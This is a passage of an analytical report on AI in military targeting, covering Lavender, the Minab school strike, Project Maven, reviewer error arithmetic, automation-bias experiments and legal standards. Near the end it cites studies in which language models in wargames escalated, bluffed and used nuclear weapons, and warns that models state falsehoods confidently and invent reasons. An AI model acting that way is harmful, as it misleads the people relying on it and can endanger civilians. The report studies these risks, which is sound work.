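Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the military knew the program was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would have included about 3,700 people who were not militants.

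Officers said they spent only seconds verifying each target, mostly by confirming that it was a man. That check would catch a woman the system had listed by mistake but not a misidentified man. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. The military told The Guardian in a statement that it directs its strikes "only towards military targets and military operatives". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack.

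Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. Another soldier who had worked with the targeting systems said that AI might flag a house whose owner has links to Hamas but does not live there. People must therefore confirm who is inside before a strike.

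Commercial models could still contribute to Lavender's errors. An officer who used the program said that its ratings draw on intelligence such as family ties and intercepted phone calls, so a call mistranslated on Azure could raise someone's rating. The error would then look like Lavender's. No public source documents such a case, but the possibility is a reason not to treat in-house and purchased programs as fully separate.

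### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and the ground beside it. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war. In March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a death toll of at least 175, while Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

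Turse reported that the Pentagon had attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". Bloomberg then traced the error in two reports, in June and September, which relied on people familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language account in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, relays the September findings. American military intelligence had for years classified the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Nobody updated the record, although satellite images had shown new walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound for almost a decade, and the building was openly in use as a school.

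One analyst did see the changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so the information never reached commanders. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), published on the website of the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, gives the same account of the note, based on Bloomberg's June report.

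The failure described so far can be explained without AI. But some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, assumed that the Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources, would identify outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes the system, answered that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform.

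There were also fewer people to do that check. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm reduction teams by about 90 percent, according to Bloomberg's sources. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Press reports linked the strike to military AI within weeks. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison doesn't fit the known facts very well, because the mistake in Minab had been in a database for years, while a drone that chooses among moving objects can pick the wrong one at the last moment.

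No language model is publicly known to have played a role in the strike. Maven almost certainly still included Claude that day, because Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology was only a day old, but that does not show that anyone used Claude on this target. If someone had asked a language model to summarise the target's file, the summary would probably have repeated the outdated entry, since the correction was stored elsewhere. A model with access to both systems might have found the contradiction. Adopters can therefore cite the case as a reason to connect more data to AI, while critics can cite it as an example of officers expecting too much of AI.

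Evidence that people trusted Maven too much would not show that Maven recommended striking the school. The Pentagon's records could show what the system proposed and who approved it. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, but the results were still unpublished in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that in September the US military still had not officially acknowledged responsibility, although Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures.

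### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

Maven was in use before it included language models, and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has used that earlier period to test whether AI makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project, which dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Maven's AI was then computer vision, so any harm it did in those years is not evidence about commercial foundation models.

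Shabibi describes a strike during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

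The AI's part in this case is unusually clear. The software was looking for vehicles and found one, but the vision model could not show the commander whether the men inside were fighters or labourers with coffee and pumpkin seeds. The usual test, which scores only how well the model detects vehicles, would have counted this as a correct answer.

Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, which it takes from The Intercept's version of the article.

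| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate of about 0.52 per strike. With totals this small, a few very deadly strikes could account for the higher rate.

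Maven may have contributed to both changes, since finding targets faster makes it possible to strike more often. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a standard that had required near certainty before a strike. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even without AI. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time.

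Researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, to separate the two causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven may still have helped, because the toll might have been higher without it. But an army that says its AI protects civilians has strike records that could support the claim, which outside researchers lack.

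## Whether testing and human review can make up for model errors

Having a person check a model's output before anyone fires protects civilians only to the extent that the person catches the model's mistakes. Armies and their suppliers cite this check when critics point to those mistakes, but no army has published how many its reviewers catch.

### What reviewers would have to catch

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and that reviewers never reject a correct nomination. If they catch half of the errors, they approve 950 targets, 50 of them wrong. If they catch nine tenths, they approve 910 targets, 10 of them wrong.

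If the system nominates ten times as many targets with the same share of errors, reviewers who still catch nine tenths of the errors will approve 100 wrong targets, as many as the smaller list would have produced without review. But they would struggle to stay that careful, because a staff that had 30 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations would have three minutes for each of 10,000. If the rush means they catch only half the errors, they will approve 500 wrong targets.

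| Nominations | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

To keep missed errors at 10 on the longer list, reviewers would have to catch 99 percent of errors with a tenth of the time for each nomination. A better model could also keep the number at 10. If only 1 percent of the 10,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers who caught 90 percent of the errors would again miss 10. Adopters can therefore use an imperfect model, but they need its error rate to fall about as fast as volume grows.

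A tenfold increase is realistic, since CSIS estimates that one occurred on the first day of the Iran war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. If so, the language model did much more than translate and summarise, although the article does not separate its work from that of Maven's other software. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

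### When the checker has the same wrong information

The example also assumes that a careful reviewer can see the error. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 wrong nominations come from an outdated database that the reviewer also uses. A reviewer who catches nine tenths of the other 60 errors will still miss 46 of the 100. Adding an equally good second reviewer or model that relies on the same database would leave about 41 errors, compared with one if every error were detectable and the two checks were independent.

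Something similar happened in Minab, where analysts using seven-year-old images reviewed the school several times without correcting its record, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with older ones.

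The official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. US doctrine provides for a separate but optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

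The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

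Using open-source material is probably the most useful change, because it gives the checker information from outside the military database. Comparing the official record with a public map might have revealed the school, but rereading the record would not have. There is no public information on which of the new checks use a language model, how many errors they find, or how many false alarms they raise.

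Maven also cannot correct the official database. When an analyst confirms that a flagged record is wrong, staff still have to correct it in the database, or the next user will find the same error. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. No rule requires the military to pause and allow an independent audit after a strike that kills many civilians, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for the government to create one.

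### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Experiments have found mixed evidence on whether reviewers suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Critics of military AI often assume that they will.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

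People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

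Future officers did better on the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment could not prove it, and the researchers had surveyed the civilians three years earlier.

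The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is reasonable if the description is true, but it also means a vendor who exaggerates a model's accuracy could make good reviewers less careful.

Trusting a machine too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds and civilians in about 45 percent. Those figures probably overstate distrust. The number of rounds is about what the design would produce if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, so in many of these "rejections" the participant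 had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

In the largest test on military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from a human intelligence officer than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

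This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a machine. It does not show that they can spot a wrong target, because a person may distrust software in general and still approve its mistakes. People may also take more care in an experiment than they would months into a war.

In Australia, 81 officer cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues added labels like those from computer-vision software to some of the clips. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the cadets made the right choice. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the study was small enough to miss a modest effect. If the result holds more widely, such labels would neither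 cause nor prevent wrongful shootings.

The cadets in Australia and at West Point could look at the person or aircraft and judge for themselves. An officer who reads a translated summary of a phone call often cannot check it unless he understands Arabic and has time to listen to the recording. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Those errors matter a great deal after Minab, where some staff assumed that Maven would warn them about outdated intelligence.

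A more accurate model may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that happened in the invented example, a model that made a tenth as many errors would reduce the number that get past review by less than a factor of ten, because reviewers would catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

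None of these experiments used a language model as the adviser. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that language models can state falsehoods confidently and invent reasons for them, which can make people readier to accept a bad recommendation. This complicates the Israeli finding that more information increases trust, since the extra information could be false. The US Army's Command and General Staff College tried language models in mission analysis, an early step in planning an operation. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the models sped up work with long texts and filled gaps in expertise, but people still had to check whether the results were realistic. Such exercises do not measure how often an officer misses a false statement about a target.

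Commanders can also cause errors that look like automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews of output from the Israeli program Lavender lasted seconds were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Better training for reviewers would not fix such a policy.

### What the tests measure

Public tests show that current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reported 50 percent for Anthropic's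 Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model failed to answer 200 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean 118 false answers and 82 admissions of ignorance. A rate of 4 percent would mean 8 false answers. An analyst who sees "unknown" will look elsewhere, but a plausible false answer doesn't prompt the analyst to do so. The Pentagon could therefore reduce its reviewers' burden by choosing a model with a lower rate.

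Still, answering factual questions is a different task from transcribing a bad phone line or summarising a file of conflicting reports. No public test appears to measure how often the models on classified networks make errors in such transcripts and summaries. The Pentagon keeps secret its own test scores, the model versions it uses for targeting, and the share of target nominations that reviewers reject. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, said the government will not tell the public whether or how the main military AI systems work.

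The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive generally doesn't cover decision-support systems that only recommend targets. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* proposes that the government fill this gap by setting standards for reliability, and for how easily people can monitor a system, before it buys one.

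### Wargames

Researchers have also had language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models of the time play eight nations. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises between newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models bluffed, tried to predict their opponents and crossed the nuclear threshold, and none ever chose to give way.

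This is a reason to keep such models away from decisions about whether to start or widen a war, but it is weak evidence about targeting. A wargame measures which action a model chooses in an invented situation, usually one without an agreed right answer, while targeting depends on facts, such as whether a building in Minab is a school. How often a model escalates in wargames may have little bearing on whether it translates Arabic correctly or confuses "payment" with part of a grenade launcher.

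### The standards that a model would have to meet

The law of war sets no maximum error rate. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a decision-support system may inform these judgements, but that people must make them and need enough time and understanding to question the system's output.

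Better software could make this duty more demanding. If Maven can compare a target with public maps in seconds, a commander can hardly claim that the comparison was not feasible. But Dorsey and Bo warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can all distort human oversight. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. UN talks focus more on these weapons than on decision support, but Project Ploughshares notes in *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* that states could in theory widen the talks.

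US intelligence agencies have more specific rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 percent. A model can help analysts meet these rules if each sentence of its summary links to the original document or recording. A fluent translation that hides an ambiguous word defeats the purpose of these rules, because the next reader cannot tell that the meaning was in doubt.

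The AI Now Institute makes the most demanding proposal, that military AI meet the engineering standards for safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. Under those standards, the developer must show before use that dangerous failures are rare enough. This is hard to show for a general-purpose model because nobody can list everything users will ask of it. It would be easier for a fixed version of the model doing one narrow task, such as translating a particular dialect, with a large set of test recordings. An army could do this now, but the result would apply only to that task and version.

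Adopters reply that unaided people do not meet such a standard either, and that the fair comparison is with human error. They have a point. People let the Minab record go out of date, and in mid-2010s Syria some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. A tired linguist can also mishear a word. But the comparison needs evidence, which an army could get by giving analysts past cases with known outcomes, with and without the model, and counting the mistakes. No army has published such a test for targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early computer vision reduced harm in Somalia.

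Even after a favourable result, analysts using AI could make more mistakes in total because they approve more targets. To use invented numbers again, suppose that analysts working alone approve 1,000 targets and get 10 percent wrong, while analysts with AI approve 10,000 and get 5 percent wrong. The second group has half the error rate but makes 500 mistakes instead of 100. As Shereshevsky says, it is an open question whether armies would strike less without the software. They might hold back, or they might go on striking as fast as their analysts could find targets.
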